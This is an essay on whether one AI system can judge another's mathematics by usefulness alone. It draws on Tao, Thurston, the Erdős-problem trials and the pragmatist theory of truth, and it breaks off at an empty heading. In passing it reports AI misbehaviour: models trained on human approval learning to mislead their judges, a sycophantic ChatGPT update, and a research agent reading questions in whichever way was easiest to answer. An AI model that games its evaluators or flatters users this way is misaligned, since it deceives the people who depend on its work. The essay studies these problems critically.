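# Whether one AI system can judge another's mathematics or science when usefulness to people is the only criterion

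## The question and the argument behind it

Mathematicians and scientists routinely judge one another's work, as when a referee advises a journal whether to publish a paper. AI systems now do some of this judging, often of work by other AI systems. In the simplest case, one system writes a proof a few hundred pages long, and a second is given the proof and asked only whether it is useful to people. The second system isn't asked whether the theorem is new or deep, or even whether the proof is correct. Can it give an answer worth having?

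Arrangements close to this already exist. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a 2026 release from OpenAI of 249 pages of mathematics, in which the file listing the results gives their review status as "agent-reviewed". AI agents had read them, but human peer review had not yet begun. The pipeline in *10 Problems* makes judging part of the search. Several models produce candidate proofs, a model from a different family grades them, and the process repeats. The designers use a different family to avoid the bias a model may show towards its own work. The grader judges whether a proof succeeds, but if it were instructed to judge usefulness instead, the case above would no longer be hypothetical.

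Much of the interest in this question comes from the volume of AI-written mathematics, because someone or something has to choose which of it people read. In October 2026, in a year when AI systems had already settled famous open problems, OpenAI published results from an internal model under the heading *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The batch held 722 papers in 372 groups, and the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Scientific American reports that peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) mentions dozens of AI-written submissions to a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. He says many are probably correct, but a substantial number are still waiting for an expert to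 volunteer to check them.

### Proofs, judges and checkers

A proof is an argument that a mathematical statement must be true. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls the precise definition David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago, in which a proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom, a starting point fixed in advance, or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last statement is the theorem. For example, if "n is even" and "if n is even, then n² is even" are both on the list, "n² is even" can come next.

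Almost all mathematicians write informal proofs, which use ordinary mathematical prose and leave out the steps a trained reader is expected to supply. A formal proof puts every step into a fixed logical language. Either kind is correct if each step follows and the steps together establish the stated conclusion, but somebody has to fill the gaps in an informal proof before they can tell whether it is correct.

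An AI judge is an AI system that reads a piece of work and returns a verdict, a score or a ranking. The form of the output varies. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* compares three software tools that measure whether an answer is faithful to its source. One returns a number from 1 to 5, another returns 0 or 1, and the third returns yes or no. If they return 3, 1 and no for the same answer, it is unclear which to trust. Other judges compare two pieces of work and pick the better one, and a series of such picks gives a ranking.

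A proof checker, such as the one inside the proof language Lean, is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. It does not check whether anyone wanted the theorem.

### Three things "can evaluate" may mean

People who disagree about whether a machine can evaluate mathematics are sometimes answering different questions. The least demanding question is whether the machine's judgments match people's, which can be measured. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, took theorems from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and asked a language model from 2024 to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each one. The model was given only the statement of each theorem, without the proof. Gangloff then paired theorems that the library's contributors had listed among their main results with unlisted theorems from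 the same subfield. The model rated the listed theorem higher in about 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For theorems on curated lists, such as a well-known list of a hundred famous theorems, the figure was 81%.

That is real evidence that a model well behind today's best can match the mathematicians' choices, but it doesn't show whether they chose well. Gangloff similarly argues that agreement among human evaluators from one culture may reflect only what they have learned together to value. A model trained on that culture's papers has been taught to value the same things.

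A second meaning is that the verdicts are right. A verdict can match human judgment and be wrong, or differ from it and be right. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. In those cases the model's verdict differed from the author's and was right. Authors need this help. In Gehrunger's chart of counterexamples to claims in 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% of the papers fall in the worst category, where a central claim needs reworking.

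A judgement of usefulness can be right or wrong, though what makes it right is less obvious than for a judgement of correctness. Work is useful if it lets people do, decide or understand something they otherwise could not, and people can be mistaken about whether it has. Tao describes proofs so heavily polished by AI that they are "easy to read and hard to learn from", because the polish removes the signs of difficulty that show a reader where to slow down. Readers might rate such a proof highly but learn little from it, and a judge that predicted their ratings perfectly would then be wrong about how useful the proof was.

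An AI judge can be right by chance, so a correct verdict is not always one that people are entitled to rely on. A mathematician about to spend a year building on a machine-written theorem needs grounds for trusting the judge that passed it, such as a record of past verdicts that someone has checked independently, or reasons the mathematician can follow. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the mass release of machine-written proofs, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) allow that AI-written proofs, Lean verifications and public examination by mathematicians all offer grounds for belief, of different kinds. They deny that any of these should carry authority merely because of its source.

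A confident tone is not a good reason to trust a proof either. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports on the first round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. The systems misquoted known results as stronger than they were and buried crucial mistakes deep in tedious calculations. A reader who finds a few pages of such a proof sound has learned very little about the rest.

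### Two readings of "only criterion"

The instruction in the opening case has an ambiguity of its own. If usefulness to people is the only criterion, does correctness still count?

On one reading, correctness matters only as a means to usefulness. The judge would approve a false theorem that prompts new work across a field and reject a flawless proof that nobody can use. It would have reason to check a step only if an error there would spoil the use. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) defend a view close to this in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that correctness, in the sense that someone could turn the proof into a formal one, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do its job in mathematics. But they don't replace correctness with usefulness entirely, because they grant that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments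 to be justified in believing a theorem.

On the other reading, usefulness is a way to rank work that people already know to be correct. A thought experiment by the mathematician Daniel Litt, recounted in Scientific American, shows why one might want such a ranking. Litt imagines a library, generated by superintelligent AI, that contains every possible proof. If all the proofs are sound, correctness doesn't help a reader choose among them, which leaves usefulness as the criterion.

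Tao's essay fits this second reading better. Tao tries to state what mathematicians want from problem solving and repeatedly amends the answer. "Solve as many unsolved problems as possible" invites wrong solutions, so Tao adds that someone must verify them. Verified proofs may be unintelligible, so the community must also be able to understand them. It must then digest and accept them, and finally work them into the definitive theory of the subject. Verification remains a requirement throughout, and everything Tao adds after it concerns what people do with the proof. These later requirements are still strict enough that Tao would regard a proof no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof checker has accepted it.

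The two readings differ greatly for the judge in the opening case. On the ranking reading, someone can first run a proof written in formal language through a checker and give the judge only what passes. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) argues that the judge then only has to decide whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. Deciding whether people have any use for the theorem would be an additional job. On the replacement reading, passing the checker settles nothing by itself.

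Published evaluations rarely make the choice explicit. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which presents an AI research assistant, states that the system's main purpose is to help mathematicians and that its achievements should be measured by that help, but it also reports scores on fixed problems. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) finds that the usual headline figures, such as pass rates, accepted proofs and resolved problems, measure different things and combine machine checking and human judgment in different proportions.

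### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about the opening case could give the numbered argument below. It is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author, though Weatherall and Wolfson, and DeMillo and Lipton, defend ideas close to parts of it.

1. To evaluate a piece of work is to compare it with something that the judge's own verdict does not fix.
2. If usefulness to people is the only criterion, that something lies in people.
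3. A human mathematician is one of the people served, so the mathematician's own response to the work is a sample of the standard. A machine's response is not.
4. So a machine can evaluate the work only through something tied to people or to the world.

The conclusion is milder than it may look at first. It leaves room for machine judges and says what they would need.

Premise 1 requires an independent standard, meaning something that can show a verdict to be wrong and that the judges' verdicts do not themselves fix. The steps of a formal proof easily meet this requirement, because the rules of logic stay the same whatever the judge decides. A counterexample to the premise would be a sound evaluation that nothing outside the judges could ever overturn. A prize jury's decision is one candidate, because the jury's vote determines who wins. Another would be the verdict of a panel of AI judges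 checked only by one another, if somebody could show that such a panel reliably settles on good work. There is also a more general objection. DeMillo and Lipton raise the old question of who checks the checker about proof checkers, and it applies to premise 1 too. If every standard needs a further standard behind it, then nobody has ever evaluated anything, and the premise requires too much. Its defenders need to explain where the comparison may stop.

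Premise 2 would fail if usefulness were a property of the work itself that any reader could find in the text. Part of Gangloff's study suggests that it is. A simple weighted sum of measurable features, such as the length of the statement and of the proof, did about as well as the language model at identifying the theorems that mathematicians single out. Adding data on how often later proofs used each theorem did not improve the results. A defender of the premise will reply that Gangloff fitted the weights to mathematicians' choices, so the formula already reflected human judgment.

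A different problem for this premise is that usefulness can depend on facts about the world outside people. Suppose a proof establishes that the software in a pacemaker cannot crash. The proof helps patients who will never hear of it, and whether it helps them depends on how the device behaves, not on what anyone thinks of the proof. The premise survives if "lies in people" includes what happens to them, but a judge could then examine the device instead of the patients. The conclusion therefore mentions the world as well as people.

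Premise 3 makes two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that one mathematician's response is a sample of the standard. That would be a poor assumption if mathematicians' tastes had little in common, or if the people served were mostly engineers and patients. Gangloff's results support the premise on taste. A single shared set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for three ways the Mathlib community singles out theorems. Individual authors' tastes were real and stable, but small compared with what they shared. The study covers only mathematicians, so the question about engineers and patients remains open.

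Most of the dispute is likely to be over the other half of premise 3, that a machine's response is no sample at all. Language models learn from what people write. Huyen calls each model "an aggregation of the masses" and infers that its judgments could represent theirs. If that is so, asking a model is like polling the people who wrote its training data, and the contrast between mathematician and machine is one of degree. The evidence so far is mixed. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are with those of people with some university mathematics and of International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many models' ratings broadly agreed with the human ones but largely failed to reproduce their spread, which weakens the case for treating them as a sample. Weatherall and Wolfson raise a worry that better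 models would not remove. Mathematicians' interests change from one half-century to the next, partly in response to new results, so a system that predicts the preferences of a fixed group will gradually stop matching those of living mathematicians. To refute this half of the premise, someone would have to show that a model can track such a change without fresh reports from the people concerned.

A direct counterexample to the conclusion would be a machine that judged usefulness correctly with no training on human writing, no reports from users, no checker and no experiments. Nobody could recognise such a machine without asking people or looking at the world. The possibility of such a machine therefore doesn't threaten the claim that we need these sources to rely on a verdict. It does threaten the stronger claim that a verdict can't be right without them, since a verdict can be right before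 anyone has confirmed it.

A critic might accept the conclusion but call it trivial, because every language model has some tie to people through its training data and so already meets the condition. The critic then has to say what kind of tie is needed and how strong it must be. Weatherall and Wolfson consider a very strong one, in which mathematicians keep telling an AI system what interests them now, as the subject changes. They still think something would be missing, because the system would be conjecturing and proving theorems for the wrong reasons. But their objection is to counting the system as a contributor to mathematics, and a system that fails that test could still be a sound judge of what others contribute.

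## What "useful to people" can mean

People can benefit from a piece of mathematics in at least four ways. They can apply it outside mathematics, use it to prove something else, learn the answer to a question they had asked, or understand the subject better. If usefulness is the only criterion, it has to specify which of these benefits count, because the same work can do very well on one and poorly on another.

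Number theory is the standard example of application. Mathematicians long pursued it largely for its own sake, and it has since found major uses in fields such as cryptography, as the logician Enayat (2026) notes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Someone who sends an encrypted message needs no number theory, but engineers often need more than the theorem. Tian and Narayanan (2026) say in *From Formulation to Articulation* that the practical value of a result in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, often depends on understanding the construction behind it. Engineers have to adapt that construction to real constraints, and knowing only that an efficient code exists gives them little to work from.

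A result can also be useful because another proof needs it. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of computer scientists who needed an unproved statement about numbers to prove that an algorithm was fast. The number theorist Carlo Pagano supplied an argument good enough for their purpose. Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, then found an independent argument with a sharper bound than any human attempt, and the group adopted it for publication.

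A result can be useful to people because it settles a question. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, at most n^(1+o(1)). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Moradifam (2026) explains in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the model constructed infinitely many arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero. People had wanted the answer for eighty years, and it would be worth something to them even if nobody used the construction again.

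The same episode includes an example of work that is useful because it helps people understand. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians checked the disproof and wrote an explanation of it. Their explanation didn't answer any other open question, but it let other people follow the idea. Liu ranks such work highest among contributions to human understanding, above solving the problem with an AI tool and far above building the tool.

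An AI system could resolve hundreds of open conjectures and still tell people very little that they wanted to know. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, most of which have probably had little attention. One prolific mathematician proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

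The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that a single result can be very useful in one way and much less so in another. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map from a complex space to itself can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It refutes the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards, so it scores very high on settling a question. But in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) observes that although anyone can verify the counterexample by hand, it is much harder to see where it came from. Liu adds that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. The counterexample scored low on understanding when it was announced, but Tao soon published an explanation,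 which could raise that score.

### Thurston's case for understanding

The best-known argument that one of these kinds matters most comes from the geometer William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thinks it is a mistake to start by asking how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of proving them. People new to computers, he says, might print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for it, because "what they want is understanding". In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thinks the people who objected mostly did not doubt the result but wanted a proof they could understand.

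Thurston's main evidence is a comparison between two periods of his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston thinks this happened because the papers were hard to learn from and he had left little for others to take credit for. He says there were still interesting questions to answer.

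When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he did nearly the opposite. He sent lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, focused on explaining his way of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs. That field flourished. The comparison is suggestive, but it comes from one person's memory of two fields that also differed in other ways. It does show that a correct theorem answering a real question can leave a field worse off, at least for a while, and that a count of solved problems would miss this harm.

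Thurston also had a stake in the argument. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example in an article warning against speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget it was partly a defence. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own needs. Unlike someone who can rebuild a proof from a hint, a less gifted reader may need the written details to understand anything.

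Thurston's essay allows for other kinds of usefulness. He grants that people sometimes want an established result only so that they can quote it and rely on it, without learning the proof. Moradifam gives two examples, the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is so long that nobody expects one mathematician to hold all of it in mind. Mathematicians use both results as tools. Understanding may be the main aim of mathematics, as Thurston believes, but a judge that counted only understanding would undervalue these two results.

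### An oracle that only answers

Enayat recounts a 1999 thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav that separates answers from everything else people get from mathematics. Rav imagines a machine called PYTHIAGORA that immediately replies "true" or "false" to any properly stated problem a mathematician types in. No such machine can exist, because of known limits on what computation can decide, but Rav asks what would happen to mathematics if it did. If the only purpose of a proof were to establish that a theorem is true, mathematicians could stop proving things, spend their time making conjectures, and use the machine to sort them.

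Rav thinks they would lose most of what they value. Proofs contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems, and the theorem only summarizes what they achieve. This is why mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. A second proof may remove an unnecessary assumption, link two fields or introduce a technique that works elsewhere. The oracle's answers would settle every question and allow those applications that only require knowing that something is true, but people would have few new methods for further work and little idea why anything was true.

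The loss may be smaller than Rav suggests, because people could extract a complete proof from the oracle's yes-or-no answers. Suppose a theorem has a formal proof. They could ask whether it has one of at most a million symbols, and adjust the number until they knew the length of the shortest. They could then ask whether a proof of that length begins with a particular symbol, and find each later symbol in the same way. This method fails for statements that are true but have no proof in the chosen formal system, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system able to express basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The method also finds the shortest formal proof, which could well be unreadable, so people would still be short of proofs they could learn from.

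Enayat himself replies that technology has made the example out of date. Current AI systems supply proofs, intermediate steps and alternative explanations as well as verdicts. He now worries that certified proofs will arrive faster than people can understand them, and that there will be no group of humans to ask how they came up with the idea. He accepts that people may learn new methods from machine-written proofs, and some already have. Feng and colleagues report that mathematicians working on a paper in arithmetic geometry compared their own solution of one problem with an AI-generated solution, preferred the machine's, and replaced the original proofs in their paper. They already knew the answer, so they gained only a better argument, which Rav's oracle could not have given them directly.

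### What happens after a problem is solved

The final version of Tao's goal has five stages: solving a problem, verifying the solution, explaining it, having other mathematicians accept it, and absorbing it into the standard theory. Tao thinks AI can help much more with some of these stages than with others.

AI has already greatly sped up problem-solving and verification in many cases, and Tao's essay assumes that this will continue. He finds AI's record on explanation mixed. Machine-written proofs have nearly flawless grammar and formatting, but they often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to new ones, and they may leave out how the result relates to earlier work. Tao expects these explanations to improve considerably. His test for whether a result is ready to publish still depends on people, because the authors must be able to give a clear, correct, expert-level talk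 on it.

Acceptance is different because other mathematicians have to digest the result and build it into their own work, and neither the author nor a tool can do that for them. Tao would allow AI filters that flag submissions with poor verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, much as journals now screen for plagiarism, but he does not believe journals can do without human referees. In absorption, the last and slowest stage, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, and teach it to students in that form. Tao considers this the most valuable stage and the one where AI can help least.

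Part of that division is true by definition. If acceptance means acceptance by mathematicians, no machine can do it. Absorption is less clear-cut, because much of the work is ordinary mathematics, and AI systems have begun to do some of it. Liu reports that Pharos, a team of AI agents running on GPT-6 Astra, took 20 hours to find a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry, with no human help. Absorption requires finding such proofs, but also deciding which proof students should learn. Tao's case is stronger there, because he thinks that decision needs broad agreement among mathematicians.

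Tao also explains why the number of solved problems used to be a fair guide to usefulness. When a person solved a hard problem, the work often produced a new technique, trained students and brought together a community. Progress on one goal of mathematics tended to come with progress on the others, so one could be used to judge the rest. He expects AI to break this link, and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Generative models are good at producing work that looks satisfactory, and AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to advertise. In terms of the four kinds, settling a question used to be evidence that somebody now understood something and had a method to reuse, but a machine can settle a question without anyone gaining either.

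Proofs are already accumulating at the early stages. About half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were unverified at release, according to Liu. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The number of problems a system solves may not be the number of questions it answers. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that the Erdős database listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary prose and has a built-in verifier that rejects the ones it finds faulty. It returned 212 candidate solutions, which human mathematicians then graded.

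| Result of human grading | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Leaving out the 12 ambiguous cases, 63 of 200 candidates (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) answered what Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid proofs of something else, often something trivial. Nobody had given Aletheia the database's conventions, so it often mistook one meaning of a technical term for another. According to the team's other paper, Aletheia also tends to interpret ambiguous questions in whichever way is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that nobody intended that reading. On problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem as the database stated it, but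 outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in his original paper.

An error that makes a problem statement easier also makes the problem more likely to be solved, so misstated problems will be over-represented among the solved ones. Software translated the conjectures in *OEIS Open* into formal language, and the paper acknowledges that some translations are probably wrong and that the wrong ones are likely to be easier to resolve.

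Four of the 13 successes were new results, and nine were already in the literature. Aletheia fully solved two problems for the first time and solved part of two more. For four others it found a solution that people later discovered in the literature, and for the remaining five it found that someone had already published one. The survey *From Solvers to Research* counts five new results and eight old ones. Feng and colleagues revised their figures as earlier solutions came to light, and at one point they had counted nine new results. The survey also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include literature searches and the database's "open" label is unreliable.

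Judged by usefulness, the nine old results deserve more credit than they would get for novelty, because anyone thinking of working on one of those problems benefits from learning that the answer exists. The four new ones are less useful than "solved an open Erdős problem" suggests. The team's experts thought none of them amounted to a research paper, and the team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. The answer to problem 1089 turned out to be an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know that Erdős had asked the question. The solution to problem 1051 was more useful, because human mathematicians and AI systems went on to generalise it in a separate paper.

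The success rate is out of date. Feng and colleagues say that the model they used was substantially weaker than the one available a month or two later, and AI systems have since solved far harder problems. Their account of the work required from experts is still relevant. The longest and hardest part was finding out whether a correct solution was new and whether it answered the intended question. They argue that people who say AI accelerates science tend to count the successes and leave out the hours that experts spend on everything else.

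### Actual, judged and predicted usefulness

Those hours matter because the actual usefulness of a piece of work is what people gain from it, minus the time and other resources they spend on it, compared with how they would have managed without it. Its judged usefulness is what people who have seen it say it is worth. Its predicted usefulness is a forecast of either one. An AI judge that reads a new proof can only predict, because nobody has used the proof yet. Testing the judge against readers' ratings shows only how well it predicts judged usefulness, and readers may judge badly, as with Tao's over-polished proofs.

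There is good evidence that people can misjudge even their own work. In a 2025 trial, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. It randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

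METR's February 2026 update, which covered newer tools, leaned towards a speed-up, but METR considered the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. The slowdown is therefore a finding about the tools of early 2025, and programming time is much simpler to measure than the value of a proof. Still, the programmers were wrong about whether the tools helped at all, even though they were judging their own work, on familiar projects, just after doing it. A mathematician who finds a machine-written proof illuminating has no comparable measurement to check that impression against.

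Moradifam thinks people are particularly at risk of this error when they judge their own understanding. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain things, a tendency they call the illusion of explanatory depth. Moradifam fears that students who read a fluent AI-written solution will mistake its fluency for their own understanding of the problem.

Training can widen the gap between judged and actual usefulness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce answers people approve of. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers from a model before and after this training, on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. The training made the model's answers more convincing but did not make the model better at the tasks.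 The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming tasks.

The people in that experiment were short of time, and the models were weaker than today's. A related problem soon appeared in ChatGPT, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it excessively flattering. The company's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users had approved of individual answers, but training on their approval probably helped make the product worse for them. If approval is the test of whether a proof is useful, AI systems that write proofs could develop the same fault in training.

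### Whose use, and when

Even a perfect measure of actual usefulness would need to specify who the people are. Thurston found that he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and that the reverse was true of other parts, so the same text was more useful to one group than to the other. Tian and Narayanan expect AI systems to increasingly use detailed research records that are too long for people to read. A lemma that only machines ever use can still count as useful to people, but only if it contributes to something that eventually reaches them.

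Weinreich would define the benefit to mathematicians differently. He argues that they value solving problems more than having the solutions, much as an athlete's job is to play well and not just to win. As evidence, he points out that mathematicians prize hard problems partly because they inspire so much research, and that they give talks about whatever they proved last, whether or not it was important. If he is right, an AI system that solves a good problem also deprives people of work they would have enjoyed.

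Thurston describes the joy of doing mathematics, but he denies that mathematicians work solely for its own sake and stresses how much they depend on one another. Weinreich nevertheless credits him with the idea that doing mathematics is an end in itself. Thurston's experience with foliations supports Weinreich's worry better than Thurston's theory does, since people left the field when someone else was solving its problems too fast. The objection is much weaker for people outside mathematics. A patient whose treatment depends on a theorem loses nothing if a machine proved it. Whoever gives the instruction to judge by usefulness to people has to decide how to weigh that patient against a graduate student in search of a problem, because the instruction doesn't settle it.

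The answer also depends on when someone asks. Thurston proved a special case of the geometrization conjecture, which describes all three-dimensional spaces, and predicted that his proof would become obsolete once somebody proved the whole conjecture. Grigori Perelman did so in 2002 and 2003, by a different method. After that, people had less need to cite Thurston's proof, but they kept using his ideas.

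Usefulness can also grow long after publication. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (Yang-Hui He, 2026) traces one example. The geometer Eugenio Calabi asked in the 1950s whether spaces of a certain type always allow a geometry with a prescribed curvature. In 1977 Shing-Tung Yau announced a proof that they do. String theorists in the 1980s needed a way to curl up six of their theory's ten dimensions, and found that the spaces Yau had shown to exist met their requirements. Mathematicians and physicists then built databases of such spaces with billions of entries. In 2017 Yang-Hui He fed some of this data to a neural network and found that it could predict geometric properties that students work hard to compute.

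A careful judge in 1977 could have correctly said that Yau had answered a question geometers had been asking for two decades. String theorists would not use the proof for some years, and the training data became useful only once suitable machine-learning methods existed. Scoring that judge on the uses that appeared within five years would have taught it to ignore most of what made the proof valuable outside geometry.

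## Whether usefulness can replace correctness

String theorists could build on Yau's theorem years after he proved it because the theorem was true. A judge that counts only usefulness would penalize a falsehood only where it would spoil some use, and the judge might not predict that use. One school of philosophy seems to remove this difficulty by defining a true belief as a useful one. On that view, a judge that measures usefulness properly has already measured truth, so its instructions leave nothing out.

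### The pragmatist theory of truth

The American philosopher William James gave the best-known version of this view in a 1907 lecture, *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*. He accepted the dictionary definition of truth as agreement with reality, and argued that an idea agrees with reality when it leads people successfully through their experience. In his example, someone lost and starving in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path and imagines a house at the end of it. If they follow the path and reach the house, the idea was true, and it saved them. James thought that saying such an idea is useful because it is true means the same as saying it is true because it is useful. He concluded that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", by which he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole.

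Critics have often taken this to mean that people may believe whatever makes them feel good. Jackman, in *William James*, calls that portrayal unfair, and IAI's *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth* calls it a caricature. The lecture supports their objection, because James compares truth there to a credit system. Most beliefs pass from person to person unchecked, as banknotes do, but the system collapses unless someone has verified some of those beliefs directly.

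James allows even less freedom in mathematics. The rules of addition apply to people's debts as strictly as to their assets, and the hundredth decimal of π is settled even if nobody has computed it. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, but his digits are wrong from the 528th onwards, and nobody noticed until the 1940s. No calculation about a real circle needs so many digits, so the mistake probably never harmed anyone who used the number. A judge looking only for harm to users would have found nothing wrong. James could still call the digits wrong, but only because the rules for calculating π give different ones.

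*The pragmatic theory of truth as developed by Peirce, James, and Dewey* recounts that Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the original pragmatist doctrine in a magazine article in 1878. Unlike James, Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates a question would eventually agree on if they carried on long enough, whether or not that opinion helps anybody. A belief could therefore serve people well for a thousand years and still be false, if further inquiry would overturn it.

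James comes close to this when he describes absolute truth as an ideal point on which people's temporary truths will some day converge. He says Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe, was expedient for centuries but is absolutely false. But he adds that people have to live by whatever truth they can get today and be ready to call it false tomorrow. A judge that followed James could give a verdict now, though later experience might reverse it. A judge that followed Peirce would have a clear aim but could never confirm that inquiry had finished.

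### Russell's objection

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell attacked the theory in two essays that he reprinted in *Philosophical Essays*. He summed it up as the claim that a truth is anything it pays to believe. Pragmatists objected that this misrepresented James, but Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, said he could never see what else James's words could mean.

Russell's main objection is that people must know a belief's effects, and whether those effects are good, before they can apply the test. Suppose a judge is deciding whether to accept a theorem, T, and its only test is whether accepting T is useful. It must first come to believe that the effects of people accepting T would be good. Call this belief E. E could be false, so the judge must test it too, and can accept it only after finding that accepting E is useful. That takes another belief about effects, which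 needs the same test, and so on without end. Russell thought the difficulty "quite insuperable". The judge could stop at some point by establishing a belief in another way, such as by looking, but then usefulness would not be its only test.

Russell also objected, more practically, that it is usually harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. This objection would hold even if someone answered the regress. He wrote that it is easier to settle whether popes have always been infallible than whether belief in their infallibility has done more good than harm. The same is true of many questions in mathematics. A referee may need an afternoon to decide whether one step of a proof follows from the step before, but would have to predict much about the next twenty years to decide whether topology will be better off by then because people accepted the theorem.

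James's proviso about the long run does not make this easier, and Russell denied that it helped at all. He pointed out that whether a belief is useful often depends on the government and the police, and that if Germany had won the Second World War, pragmatists would have had to call the Nazi creed true.

Some pragmatists make the weaker claim that usefulness is a sign of truth, not what truth means. Russell explains the difference with a library catalogue. People consult the catalogue because it is quicker than searching the shelves. But when they say that the library has a book, they mean that it is on a shelf, and a catalogue could list books the library has lost. Someone has to compare a catalogue with the shelves before anyone has reason to trust it. In the same way, Russell argues, people could establish that usefulness is a sign of truth only by finding the two together in many cases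 where they already knew what was true. Anyone who wanted to treat an AI judge's usefulness scores as evidence that proofs are correct would first have to compare the scores with many proofs whose correctness somebody had settled by other means.

### The pragmatist reply

In *The Meaning of Truth*, James answered that he had never said satisfaction was enough to make a belief true. He held that satisfaction is necessary, but that the belief must also lead to a reality, and without that reality he would call the belief false however satisfying it was. He also granted that a belief is useful in the everyday sense only because the things it is about exist.

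This suggests an answer to the regress. People don't have to test every belief by its usefulness, because they can stop when they see the house at the end of the path or, in mathematics, see that one line follows from another. A pragmatist can add that every theory of truth has to let people stop checking somewhere, so the regress isn't a problem only for James's theory.

The answer works, but it gives up what James's theory would need for usefulness to replace correctness. Someone who has reached the house can see it and no longer asks whether believing in it is useful. Russell had already pointed out that James's theory takes such facts for granted and does not test them by their usefulness. So even on James's account, a judge of usefulness needs access to facts that usefulness does not settle.

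Russell and James also agreed that "other people exist" and "it is useful to believe that other people exist" are different claims. Russell thought James had confused them, but James replied that he had always kept them apart, since one is about other people and the other is about a belief. He wrote that somebody could accept that the belief is useful without logically having to accept that other people exist. So if a judge reports only that a theorem would be useful to believe, it has not yet given anyone a reason to believe the theorem.

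### Correct proofs and valuable proofs

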